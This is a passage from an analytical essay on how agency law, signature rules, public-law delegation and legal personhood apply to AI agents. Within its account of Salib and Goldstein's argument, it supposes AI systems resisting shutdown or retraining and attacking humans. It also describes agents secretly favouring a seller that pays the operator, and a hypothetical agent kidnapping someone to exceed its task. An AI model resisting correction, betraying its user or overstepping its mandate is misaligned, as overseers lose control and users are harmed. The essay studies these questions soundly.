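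DeMott sees an advantage in the rule too, because outsiders usually find it hard to prove what a company knew. Mik objects that the rule was designed for human brains, and that what a neural network "knows" is hard to extract from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This objection is stronger for facts a model learned in training than for the supplier documents, which the company can search.

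### The Roman slave

Samir Chopra and Laurence White defended a different view in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), which Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) calls the most comprehensive treatment of the subject. They proposed that the law could treat sufficiently capable programs as the legal agents of the people who use them without first making the programs legal persons. The aim was to protect users and the people they deal with, not to give programs rights. Courts could then use the rules on authority to decide which contracts should bind a user.

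They compared such programs to slaves in ancient Rome. Under Roman law, slaves were property and could own nothing, but they ran shops and ships and made contracts on which their masters were liable. A master was fully liable if he had authorised the deal or put the slave in charge of the business it belonged to. Otherwise he generally owed no more than his gain from the deal plus the value of the *peculium*, a fund that the slave managed but the master owned.

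Under these rules, because the manufacturer put the software in charge of buying parts, it would probably have to pay the full $80,000 unless the supplier knew of the limit. Someone who gave a household assistant a prepaid account of $500, and no wider job, might lose only the $500 and whatever she had gained.

The comparison with Roman slaves shows that a legal system can let something bind others without recognising it as a person. It is much weaker evidence of how AI agents would behave in that position. A slave was a human being who understood instructions, feared punishment and sometimes hoped to buy his freedom. Roman law denied him personhood although he had every natural quality of a person, whereas people disagree about whether AI agents have any of those qualities.

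Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* proposes a compromise in which the model remains a tool and its user is responsible for what it does, unless it wildly exceeds the scope set by the user agreement and the prompts. Courts or arbitrators would work out the details case by case, guided by agency law. The newsletter's example of wildly exceeding the scope is an AI agent that kidnaps an airline executive's son to get free tickets. An agent that spends $80,000 instead of $50,000 has also exceeded its scope, but much less severely, so much would depend on how "wildly" is interpreted.

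### Authority for the $80,000 order

Under the Restatement, actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has communicated. A court could apply this test to the parts order without deciding whether software has beliefs, because no reasonable reader of "spend no more than $50,000" would think the company wanted to spend $80,000.

An agent has more discretion when the instructions are vaguer. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who may spend up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. Actual authority includes *implied* authority to do what the task seems to need, so he can reasonably choose a $95 private courier over the $75 postal service. If he spends $150, he may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

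If the AI agent says its limit is $100,000, that message would not create apparent authority, because it does not come from the manufacturer. The login is some evidence of authority, but past dealings are better evidence. If the manufacturer has already paid for three orders of about $80,000 from the same login, the supplier has good reason to trust a fourth. If the account is a week old and the previous order was for $2,000, a careful supplier would call the manufacturer first.

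Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority, so a retired AI agent could still have the power to place orders. Even without apparent authority, a company may be liable if it carelessly lets a supplier believe that an order is on the company's account and the supplier acts on that belief, for example by cutting parts to a special size.

These rules and the treatment of AI agents as tools usually lead to the same result:

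| Facts | Human buyer | AI agent treated as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| The company has paid for similar orders before | The company has to pay, because the buyer had apparent authority | The company has to pay, because the order is its own |
| The supplier knows of the $50,000 limit | The company does not have to pay | Probably the same, because the supplier knew that the company did not mean to make this offer |
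| The supplier has never dealt with the company | It depends on whether the buyer's job or login suggested that she could place such an order | The company probably has to pay, unless the supplier had reason to suspect a mistake |

So the manufacturer is worse off with software mainly when the supplier knows little about it. A court could remove even that difference by applying apparent authority to AI agents by analogy, as DeMott suggests. UETA would allow this, because it attributes the order to the manufacturer but leaves the order's legal effect to other law. If the supplier also used software to accept the order, the court would have to ask what the supplier's staff could reasonably have believed, since none of them had seen the order.

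The manufacturer might also decide that it wants the parts. Ratification lets a principal adopt an unauthorised act afterwards. DeMott's *Ratification* describes it as a one-sided expression of assent that binds the principal as if the agent had acted with actual authority. Suppose the order was placed on a Friday and valve prices rose by 20% over the weekend. If a human buyer had placed it, the manufacturer could approve it on Monday and insist on Friday's price, as long as the supplier had not withdrawn first.

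The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires a conscious decision made with full knowledge of the relevant events. If the manufacturer's accounting software pays the invoice before anyone notices, the payment is probably not ratification. But it may well help create apparent authority for the next large order, because the supplier will have seen the company pay.

Treating the AI agent as a tool also creates a problem for ratification. A company can ratify only the acts of someone who was its agent or purported to be. The Ninth Circuit applied this rule in a case about an unauthorised advertising text message. Four of the five companies that the recipient sued could not have ratified the message, because the sender was not their agent and had not claimed to be. If an AI agent is only a tool, there may be no agent's act to ratify. The manufacturer would then have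 to argue on Monday that the order had been its own all along, even if it had spent the weekend preparing to deny that.

Many businesses may prefer to honour the commitments their software has made. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a chief executive whose customer service software quoted wrong prices. He honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more errors.

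### Discipline without punishment

Agency law also exists to keep agents honest. An agent usually knows more than the principal, has some freedom to choose and may not put the principal's interests first. Economists call this the principal–agent problem, and Kolt finds it in AI agents too. In one of Kolt's examples, a user tells an AI agent to turn a $100,000 investment into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it must ask for consent or whether it can pass work to other agents. A user who sees only the account balance also cannot tell honest sales from sales won with fake reviews.

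The duty of loyalty is meant to cover what instructions leave out. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and pays $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The agent has followed the instruction, and the user may never learn of the cheaper offer, but a human agent who did this would have breached the duty. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* points out that a developer can build in such a preference through settings the user never sees.

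*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on Inyoung Cheong's website, argues that the risk of losing money, reputation or freedom deters human agents from cheating but cannot deter an AI agent. Kolt adds that monitoring and enforcement may also fail, because AI agents work at great speed and scale and make decisions that people cannot interpret. Penalties can still affect the companies behind an AI agent, but those companies can change the software only if they can find out what went wrong.

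Desai and Riedl would rather use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and let engineers prevent them. They rely heavily on APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. A supplier's API could reject every order from the manufacturer above $50,000, whatever reasons the AI agent gave. A human buyer with the same limit might exceed it despite the risk of dismissal. Desai and Riedl consider API controls arguably stronger than the law's discipline of human agents.

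They are probably right about spending limits, as long as someone sets them. But many AI agents don't work through narrow interfaces. Kolt describes OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser much as a person does. An API also does little to ensure loyalty, because it can enforce a maximum price but can't detect why the agent chose the $450 seller. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that current computer science lacks a duty of loyalty, and they want developers to include one when training models to act on human values. Until now, developers have mostly trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

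*Agents Aren't Agents* doubts that an AI agent could be loyal in the way agency law requires. The company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who adds instructions and the user all shape what it does, and the developer's instructions override the user's for safety reasons. An AI agent loyal only to its user would be an "AI henchman" that carried out illegal orders. The paper concludes that AI agents would be unfit to be legal agents even if the law made them persons.

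This goes too far. A human lawyer also follows rules her client did not write, and refusing to forge a document does not make her disloyal. An outside rule makes an agent disloyal when the rule serves someone else's interests at the principal's expense. A ban on buying stolen valves is compatible with loyalty to the manufacturer, but secretly favoring suppliers who pay commission is not. The Restatement even permits some conflicts of interest if the agent discloses the important facts, deals fairly and gets the principal's consent.

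The paper's objection to treating AI agents as *subagents* is more convincing. A subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to do part of the principal's work. In the paper's example, LitAI, a fictional literary agency, uses AI agents to pitch a new author's book to publishers. A subagent would have to be personally liable to the author and put her interests above LitAI's, and the software can't reliably do either. So LitAI itself is the author's agent and is responsible for everything its software does.

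### *Mobley v. Workday*

A similar theory underlies *Mobley v. Workday*, an American case in which the alleged agent is the software's vendor. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. According to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, he had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday.

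Mobley needed a legal basis for suing Workday, since it was not an employer he had hoped to work for. In January 2024, the court dismissed his first complaint because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency (Law and the Workplace, 2024). He then added a claim that Workday was the employers' agent, and Judge Rita Lin allowed that claim to proceed in July 2024.

Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) sets out Judge Lin's reasoning. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting candidates or moving them on to an interview. One rejection reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Lin distinguished Workday's tools from spreadsheets and email programs, to which employers delegate no responsibility. She also imagined a vendor that secretly designed its tool to screen out graduates of historically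 black colleges. If the vendor could not be an agent and the employers knew nothing about the design, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

According to DeMott, a tool's sophistication has no bearing on whether the tool is an agent. This is compatible with *Mobley*, where sophistication matters only to whether the tool's vendor is an agent. But Lin's ruling is weak evidence about who can bind a company to a contract, because she was interpreting anti-discrimination statutes, which she read broadly, and deciding only whether Mobley's allegations were sufficient.

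The case is still undecided. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 22 June 2026 Lin let claims under Californian law and federal disability law continue. She dismissed a separate claim of racial disparate impact (that a practice disadvantages a group, whatever its purpose). She also dismissed a claim that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same procedures for its own hiring.

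On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide class actions and asked the court to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine agency job by job. It also argues that no evidence shows its AI features scored most of the people who joined that group. By its account, applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

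A manufacturer might make a similar claim about a procurement platform that ran its AI purchasing agent. If the platform were the manufacturer's agent, it would owe the manufacturer loyalty and need its consent before taking commission from suppliers. The platform might deny in its terms of service that it is anyone's agent, but such a label is not decisive in American law. A platform that chooses suppliers and spends its customers' money under their control could still be their agent.

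## Can an AI system sign, certify or take an official decision?

Most purchases require no formalities, so a court can treat a machine's order as the company's without asking who placed it. Other acts, such as a lawyer signing a court filing or a tax commissioner waiving interest, take effect only if a particular kind of person performs them. An AI agent can produce documents that look the same, but they may have no legal effect.

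### What a signature does

A signature on a contract identifies the signer and shows that she agrees to the text. It also lets others hold her responsible if the text is false or she had no authority to sign it. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller pointed out in 1941 that formalities also have a cautionary function, because they make people stop and think before they commit themselves.

A signature can serve one of these functions without the others. The two witnesses to an English will vouch only that they saw it signed, and don't agree to anything in it. A finance director who signs a sale of land expresses agreement, but on behalf of her company, so the signatory and the contracting party are separate roles.

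In the United States, UETA defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person executes or adopts "with the intent to sign the record". A company counts as a person, so no human has to apply the signature. If the manufacturer's AI agent puts the company's name on a parts order, the signature is the manufacturer's, not the agent's, provided that the company intended the agent's orders to count as signed when it set up the agent.

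The weakness, as with the contract itself, is that a general intention has to substitute for a specific one. That is good enough for an order of valves but much less satisfactory for a certificate that the valves passed a pressure test, because the certificate is worth having only if somebody checked.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, only a natural person (a human being) can be a signatory, and the UK's version has the same definition. A company instead creates an electronic *seal*, which is evidence that a document came from the company and that nobody has altered it since. Companies can also seal software code, so a seal does not in itself express agreement to anything.

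Under eIDAS, an AI agent can be neither a signatory nor the creator of a seal. If an agent applies a manufacturer's seal to an order, the seal is the manufacturer's and identifies it as the order's source. Other law determines whether the order binds the manufacturer, because eIDAS does not govern the validity of contracts.

Giving the agent a purchasing manager's personal signing key is riskier. Under eIDAS, a "qualified" signature, the most secure kind, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. The manager may let another firm look after her signing device, but she must keep sole control over its use. She has little such control if an AI agent chooses and signs contracts while she is asleep. The signature might still be some evidence of agreement, but the company could not safely rely on it where a handwritten signature is compulsory. The company's seal might not help either, because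 the EU's rules accept a representative's qualified signature in place of a required seal but contain no general rule allowing the reverse.

### Roles reserved for human beings

Under section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, every company director must be a natural person, so an AI agent can advise the board but cannot sit on it. The section gives no reason, but Delaware's courts have long refused to let directors vote by proxy, because a director owes the company her own judgement. Delaware is now exploring AI in company management, but GovTech's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox* reports that the secretary of state thought "human touches" in the state's rules would probably stop an AI system from starting a limited liability company.

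The UK's rule is looser than Delaware's. Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person, but the others may be companies. The aim was to ensure that there is always an individual to hold to account, whereas Delaware's rule protects the judgement of each board member. Parliament voted in 2015 to require all directors to be human, with exceptions, but governments then went years without bringing that requirement into force.

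Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign each filing in her own name. A party without a lawyer signs personally. A lawyer who presents a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its factual claims have, or are likely to have, supporting evidence and that its legal arguments are tenable. In *Pavelic & LeVasseur v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that judges could penalise only the lawyer who signed, not her firm, because the rule was meant to impress on signers that their responsibility was personal and could not be delegated. Since a 1993 amendment, firms have normally been liable too.

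A New York judge applied the rule in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), fining two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research, and the other had signed without checking any of the cases. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he stressed that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. An AI agent could write and even submit such a document, but it could not supply the certification that comes with a lawyer's signature, which has value because the person signing risks her money and her licence.

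Courts followed the same pattern when the computer scientist Stephen Thaler named his AI systems as inventors and authors. The US Federal Circuit (2022) and the UK Supreme Court (2023) held that an inventor must be a human being, and the District of Columbia Circuit (2025) held that US copyright law requires a human author.

### Who may use a public power?

Public officials get their powers from statutes that name the holder. Under a long-standing rule against sub-delegation, someone to whom Parliament has delegated a power may not pass it on unless the statute allows it. If a statute lets a tax commissioner waive interest, she cannot give that job to a friend or a contractor, because Parliament chose her and can call her to account.

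Large departments could not function if the rule were applied strictly. The English Court of Appeal avoided this result in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), which concerned the wartime requisition of a food factory. A civil servant had made the decision, and the minister had never looked at it. The court held that the decision was, in law, the minister's own, because the minister answers to Parliament for the department's staff.

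A minister could answer to Parliament for software too, so a court might extend *Carltona* to an AI agent. But the principle also relies on the minister giving work to suitably senior people, who have duties of their own and can refuse to act unlawfully. In Australia, a computer system needs express authority in legislation before it can make an administrative decision, according to the *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from OPC, the office that drafts the country's federal bills.

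### The letter nobody read

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether a tax officer had used his power to waive interest. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. The officer in charge, Mr Celantano, could legally waive all of it, but he wrongly believed that he needed a senior colleague's approval for amounts above A$75,000.

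After speaking to Pintarich, Celantano typed some details into a template. A computer turned them into a letter, which went out without Celantano reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 and stated that this figure included interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The office later said it had not decided anything about the interest, and in 2016 it waived only a small part of it. Pintarich argued that the office had already used the power by sending the letter, so it could not use it again.

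All three judges thought Pintarich had relied on the natural reading of the letter, but two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had decided to give Pintarich time to pay, but he had reached no conclusion about the interest. The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair, and expected such cases to be rare. Pintarich also tried to argue that the letter was a contract, or that the office had to stand by what it had told him, but he raised these points too late.

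Justice Kerr dissented. In his view, an officer with authority who sends out what looks like a decision has made one, even if it is not the one he meant to make. If Celantano had dictated a letter and signed the typist's mistaken version unread, the office could not have disowned it. A tax demand from a dog catcher would be different, because nobody could mistake it for an official act. Kerr added that complex decisions made without human mental processes were rapidly becoming normal, and that the legal idea of a decision had to change to reflect this. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal, as The Tax Institute (2018) reported.

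Kerr's argument is more persuasive. A company that sent such a letter to a customer would normally be bound by it, even if it could prove that its clerk had something else in mind. The majority's test also gives odd results for AI. Suppose the tax office lets an AI agent read each request, weigh the reasons and write the reply. No human reaches a conclusion, so on this test there may be no decision. The office could then go back on any waiver it regretted, and a person whose request the system had refused might struggle to identify a decision to challenge.

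The majority left some room to avoid this. They offered their test as a general description that might not fit every issue, and both sides had assumed that the power could be used only by making a decision. *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article on the case, argues for a flexible, modern interpretation of the word "decision".

### Deeming a computer's decision to be an official's

Legislatures can avoid the problem by declaring whose decision it is. Kerr cited section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, under which a computer program's decisions are treated as those of a government agency. OPC says the usual formula is that a decision the system makes "is taken to be made by" a named office-holder, such as the minister or the secretary who heads the department. This formula is a statutory version of Searle's "counts as". The program's output counts as the secretary's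 decision, though the secretary may never hear of the case, and the secretary keeps the power to decide.

OPC's stated reason is that accountability requires a natural person to have ultimate responsibility. Yet its list of suitable nominees includes an agency with separate legal personality, which is not a natural person. In practice, the formula gives an appellant a decision to challenge and an opponent who has to defend it, but it does not ensure that anyone has thought about the case.

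That hardly matters when a program checks whether a business name is already taken, but it matters more when the answer requires judgement. In 2026 the Australian government proposed a bill to allow automated decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. Its *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) says these decisions would be subject to protections and requirements. A commentary from UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, objects that the bill covers discretion and evaluative judgement, so a computer could determine what support a person needs.

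FeedBagel's *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions* quotes the bill as also covering "a state of mind being formed". The clause might formally satisfy the *Pintarich* majority, but it would not mean that anyone had considered whether the applicant needs a new wheelchair. The government was still amending the bill in August, according to the Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). A rival proposal from Kate Chaney MP (2026) would let humans override computer-generated decisions across government. The government is unlikely to support her proposal because it is developing its own safeguards.

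### Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

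Courts have made it harder for an organisation to get around the word "solely" by employing a clerk to click "approve". In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a woman had failed to get a loan after a German credit agency gave the lender her score. The agency argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same year, Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that staff had reviewed its decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, but the court found the staff's role little more than symbolic.

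In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had actually used her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough.

In these rulings, the courts considered what determined the outcome rather than who officially signed the decision. This does not give the software any power, though. The rulings also protect only human beings, so a construction firm that loses a public tender because of an algorithm's decision cannot rely on Article 22.

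### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a chatbot called Diella would become a minister and make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Diella had been helping people find documents on a government website. The state's information technology agency had built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*.

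The presidential decree gave Diella no powers. According to AI World, Article 2 makes the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Diella was not on the official list of the 16-member cabinet, and that the constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. Newsday (2025) reported that when journalists asked President Bajram Begaj whether the arrangement was constitutional, he stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post.

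The decree therefore added to Rama's responsibilities and created no new office-holder. Authority still rests with the prime minister, although Diella's avatar told parliament, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional". Diella's case is also a useful test of the view that recognition is enough for a role. Ministers' powers come from the constitution, so newspapers around the world could not give a chatbot a vote in cabinet by calling it a minister.

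Many critics objected mainly to what the software might conceal. Opposition politicians believed the government would use it to hide graft, according to Fortune (2025). In *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, Sula (2026) called it a smokescreen for embezzlement. Artan Fuga, a communications professor, told DW that Rama had given the opposition an avatar to argue about instead of the government's programme. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, complained that outsiders did not know what data Diella relied on or who maintained it. This last objection matters most for tenders, because a losing bidder needs to know whose choices shaped the result.

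A year later, the agency that built Diella was under investigation over an alleged bid-rigging scheme, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegation does not show that anyone used Diella to rig a tender, but it does expose a gap in Rama's promise, because people can bribe whoever configures a chatbot even if they cannot bribe the chatbot itself.

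On 17 November 2026 Rama went further and presented a new procurement system in which Diella will take part in every stage, from bidders' documents and the price ceiling to the evaluation of offers, according to Mapo's *Diella futet në çdo hallkë të tenderëve*. VloraNews' *Modeli i ri i prokurimeve publike nën mbikëqyrjen e Diellës* explains that ministries will buy through a central purchasing body, and 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella.

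If this goes ahead, Diella could have real influence over who wins public money, which its title did not give it. Officials would presumably keep the legal power to award contracts. As in *SCHUFA*, much would depend on whether they ever depart from the software's ranking.

### Humans who sign without reading

A person can sign a document without reading it. In 2010 Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the American lender GMAC Mortgage, admitted under oath that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. In many of them he swore that he personally knew the facts, though he had not read the files. An AI agent could have read every file. If the only reason to reserve a role for humans is to ensure good judgement, a careful AI agent might do better than a tired human.

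A stronger reason to have a person sign is that the person can be made to answer for the statement. Lawyers could question Stephan because he had signed the statements. His answers helped to expose the practice across the industry, and five large mortgage companies later agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion. Someone who signs a document without reading it risks her own job, money or licence, which gives her a reason to read the next one. The companies would also have been liable for false statements made by software, but no individual would have sworn to them.

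Having a human sign AI-drafted decisions works only if the signer has the time and authority to refuse. An official who must approve 400 of them a day, and whose manager queries every rejection, adds little except someone to blame. If the institution wants her to use her judgement, it has to give her fewer files, show her the evidence as well as the recommendation, and record how often she disagrees.

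Some people would still want a human to decide even if the human were no more accurate. A disabled woman who loses her funding may feel that she was owed a hearing by someone who can imagine living without it. Her complaint is about respect, so a low error rate would not resolve it. An appeal to a human who could change the result would meet part of it. The complaint is much weaker for a parking permit than for disability support, so it does not justify reserving every official decision for a human.

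*Pintarich* shows why it matters who can invoke such a requirement. The tax office benefited from its own failure to have a human think about the decision, at the expense of the man who had trusted its letter. A requirement meant to protect the people affected should work in their favour. The agency would then stay bound by a waiver that its system issued in the ordinary course of business, as Kerr proposed, unless the recipient had reason to suspect a mistake. Someone whom the system refused could insist that a human review the case, as Article 22 often allows.

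## Should the law let an AI system be a party in its own name?

Under present law, if the orders and letters that AI systems produce have any legal effect, they are the acts of people or companies. A legislature could change this by making some AI systems legal persons. The manufacturer's purchasing agent could then buy valves in its own name, and it would own the valves and owe the $80,000. The supplier would object if the agent had no money. Most arguments for legal personhood concern AI systems that are more independent than a purchasing agent, or whose owner nobody can find.

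### A bundle of rights and duties

John Chipman Gray, an American jurist, wrote in 1909 that a legal person need only have rights or duties, not both. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes this as the dominant view. Under this view, a legal system can make almost anything a legal person, and American law has done so with companies and ships.

The definition fits some cases badly. Laws against cruelty seem to give animals a right, yet American courts have refused to treat animals as persons. Visa Kurki, a Finnish legal philosopher, therefore describes personhood as a bundle of separate "incidents". Active incidents include making contracts and bearing liability, while passive ones include owning property and not being property oneself. No single incident is necessary or sufficient for personhood. A baby, for example, is a person although she can't make contracts or commit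 crimes.

Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, separates the debates over whether AI systems matter morally, whether they can be responsible for harm, and whether they could play a more independent part in commerce. A legislature could let a share-trading program make contracts in its own name and still let its operator delete the program. The last column below shows a hypothetical grant of that kind.

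| | Small child | Company | AI system with trading rights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes contracts in its own name | Mostly not | Yes | Yes |
| Owns property | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least a fund to pay its debts |
| Goes to court | Through an adult | Yes | Yes, over its contracts |
| Bears liability | Generally not | Yes | Yes, up to the value of its fund |
| Is safe from being bought and sold | Yes | No | No |
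| Votes in elections | No | No | No |

The law could therefore let an AI system make contracts without giving it a right to vote or a right to exist. But it would also have to let the system own money, so that it could pay for what it buys.

### An AI trustee

A trustee holds property for someone else's benefit, as when a grandmother leaves shares to a bank for her grandson. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, Solum (1992) asked whether an AI system could serve as a trustee and imagined it taking over in stages. At first, a human trustee consults the program about investments. Later, the program trades the shares and pays the grandson, while the human signs whatever needs a signature. Finally, someone setting up a new trust names the program as trustee to save the human's fee.

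Solum considered two main objections. The first was that a careless trustee has to make good the loss, and the program has no money of its own. He answered that insurance could cover it. The second was that the program might lack the judgement to deal with a market crash, a lawsuit or a beneficiary's plea for an early payment. A human could step in at such times, but a critic might reply that she would then be the real trustee. That reply seems weak if she steps in only once in ten years.

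The argument depends on a program that is competent in ordinary conditions, an insurer willing to cover it, and a human in reserve. These premises are much easier to accept now than in 1992, but they show only that an AI trustee would be workable. A bank can already act as trustee, run the same software and pay for any mistakes. Leaving out the bank would have to save a great deal of money to justify creating a new kind of legal person.

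### Trade as a reason to cooperate

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want AI systems to have rights for the sake of human safety. They expect companies to build systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work and whose goals partly conflict with human ones. The owner of such a system would want to switch it off or retrain it, and the system would have reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with invented payoffs:

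| | AI system attacks | AI system does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI system 0 |
| Humans do not attack | Humans 0, AI system 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the other side attacks, attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0, and if it doesn't, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

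Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI system with punishment would not deter it, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. People would have to give something up each time they honoured a right not to be switched off, so the AI system would doubt that they would keep honouring it.

Trade benefits both sides. Suppose an AI system develops vaccines in return for computing time, and each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. A court can enforce a contract for a single vaccine but not a general promise of peace, because the winner of a war might leave no court to sue in. The AI system would also need the right to own what it earned and to sue anyone who damaged it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose granting rights of contract, property and tort (the law of compensation for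 harm) together.

The argument requires AI systems to have lasting goals, respond to incentives, and trust courts to go on enforcing their contracts, but it does not require them to be conscious. It also requires people to still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein concede that the plan fails in the long run if human labour becomes worthless to AI systems, but they think comparative advantage may prevent this. Even an AI system that is better than people at everything may gain by paying them for the work at which its lead is smallest, to free its own time for more valuable work. However, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage that a person can live on, and an AI system that can copy itself cheaply may have little need to save time.

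Even with trade, peace in the model is possible but not certain. Attacking is still the best response to an attack, so a side that distrusts the other still has a reason to strike first. The result also depends on how patient the parties are. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less to a party than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from attacking. Salib and Goldstein leave such discounting out of the model and suggest that it would generally just raise the number of exchanges needed. That is reasonable for parties that trade thousands of times a day, which would have to be extraordinarily impatient to discount by 0.1% per exchange, but less so for parties that trade once a year.

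Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims, for example, have less religious violence today. But neither group of traders could expect to become far more capable than the other within a few years, as an AI system might.

None of this is a reason to make the manufacturer's purchasing agent a party. The agent buys parts for the manufacturer, and giving it a right to keep its earnings would defeat the purpose of using it.

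### Something to sue

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a flexible bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems. They propose assigning different ones in different contexts. For contracts, a society could define an AI "individual" so that there is something to sanction if a deal goes wrong.

Shipping law has long similarly allowed lawsuits against a ship itself. If a foreign ship damages a pier in an American port and its owner is out of reach, the victim can sue the ship, and the court can seize and sell it. This works even though a ship has no feelings. Leibo and colleagues likewise do not require AI systems to have feelings or moral understanding.

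They do need the AI system to have something worth seizing and to be identifiable later as the same system. A ship meets both conditions because it is large and expensive. An AI agent might not, since its operator could empty its account overnight and start an identical copy under another name. A law could require an AI agent to have a registered identity and a locked deposit before it could trade. But the authorities would then usually know who had registered the agent and paid the deposit, and could make that person liable instead. This kind of personhood would be most useful if that person had died or disappeared while the software was still running and the deposit was still in place.

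### Who pays, and who is to blame?

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, in *Of, For, and By the People*, conclude that the difficulty of holding "electronic persons" accountable outweighs the doubtful moral interests that personhood might protect. They worry that people would use AI persons as liability shields, and that these persons might be unable to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a manufacturer registered its purchasing agent as a person, gave it $1,000 and let it order $80,000 worth of parts for the factory. The supplier could recover only $1,000 from the agent, and the manufacturer would owe nothing.

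Something similar happened with another kind of artificial person, the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to stabilise the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985 and left banks and metal brokers with enormous losses. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the member governments were not liable for the Council's debts. The governments later paid part of the debts in a settlement.

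Defenders of AI personhood can reply that company law already permits liability shields. The manufacturer could set up a subsidiary with $1,000 and have it order the parts. Suppliers protect themselves by asking for a guarantee or payment in advance, and they could ask the same of an AI buyer. This is a fair answer for people who choose to trade with an AI system, but a pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot had no chance to ask for either. Compulsory insurance would protect her, but the law could require the robot's operator to buy it without making the robot a person.

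Pope Leo XIV's objection is about responsibility more than money. On 30 October 2026 he told a meeting of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risked obscuring human responsibility (Catholic Culture, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*). He wanted the humans who developed AI agents to bear clear responsibility for what the agents did, according to AFPBB News (2026). InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) summarized his point in its headline by calling machines instruments, not persons.

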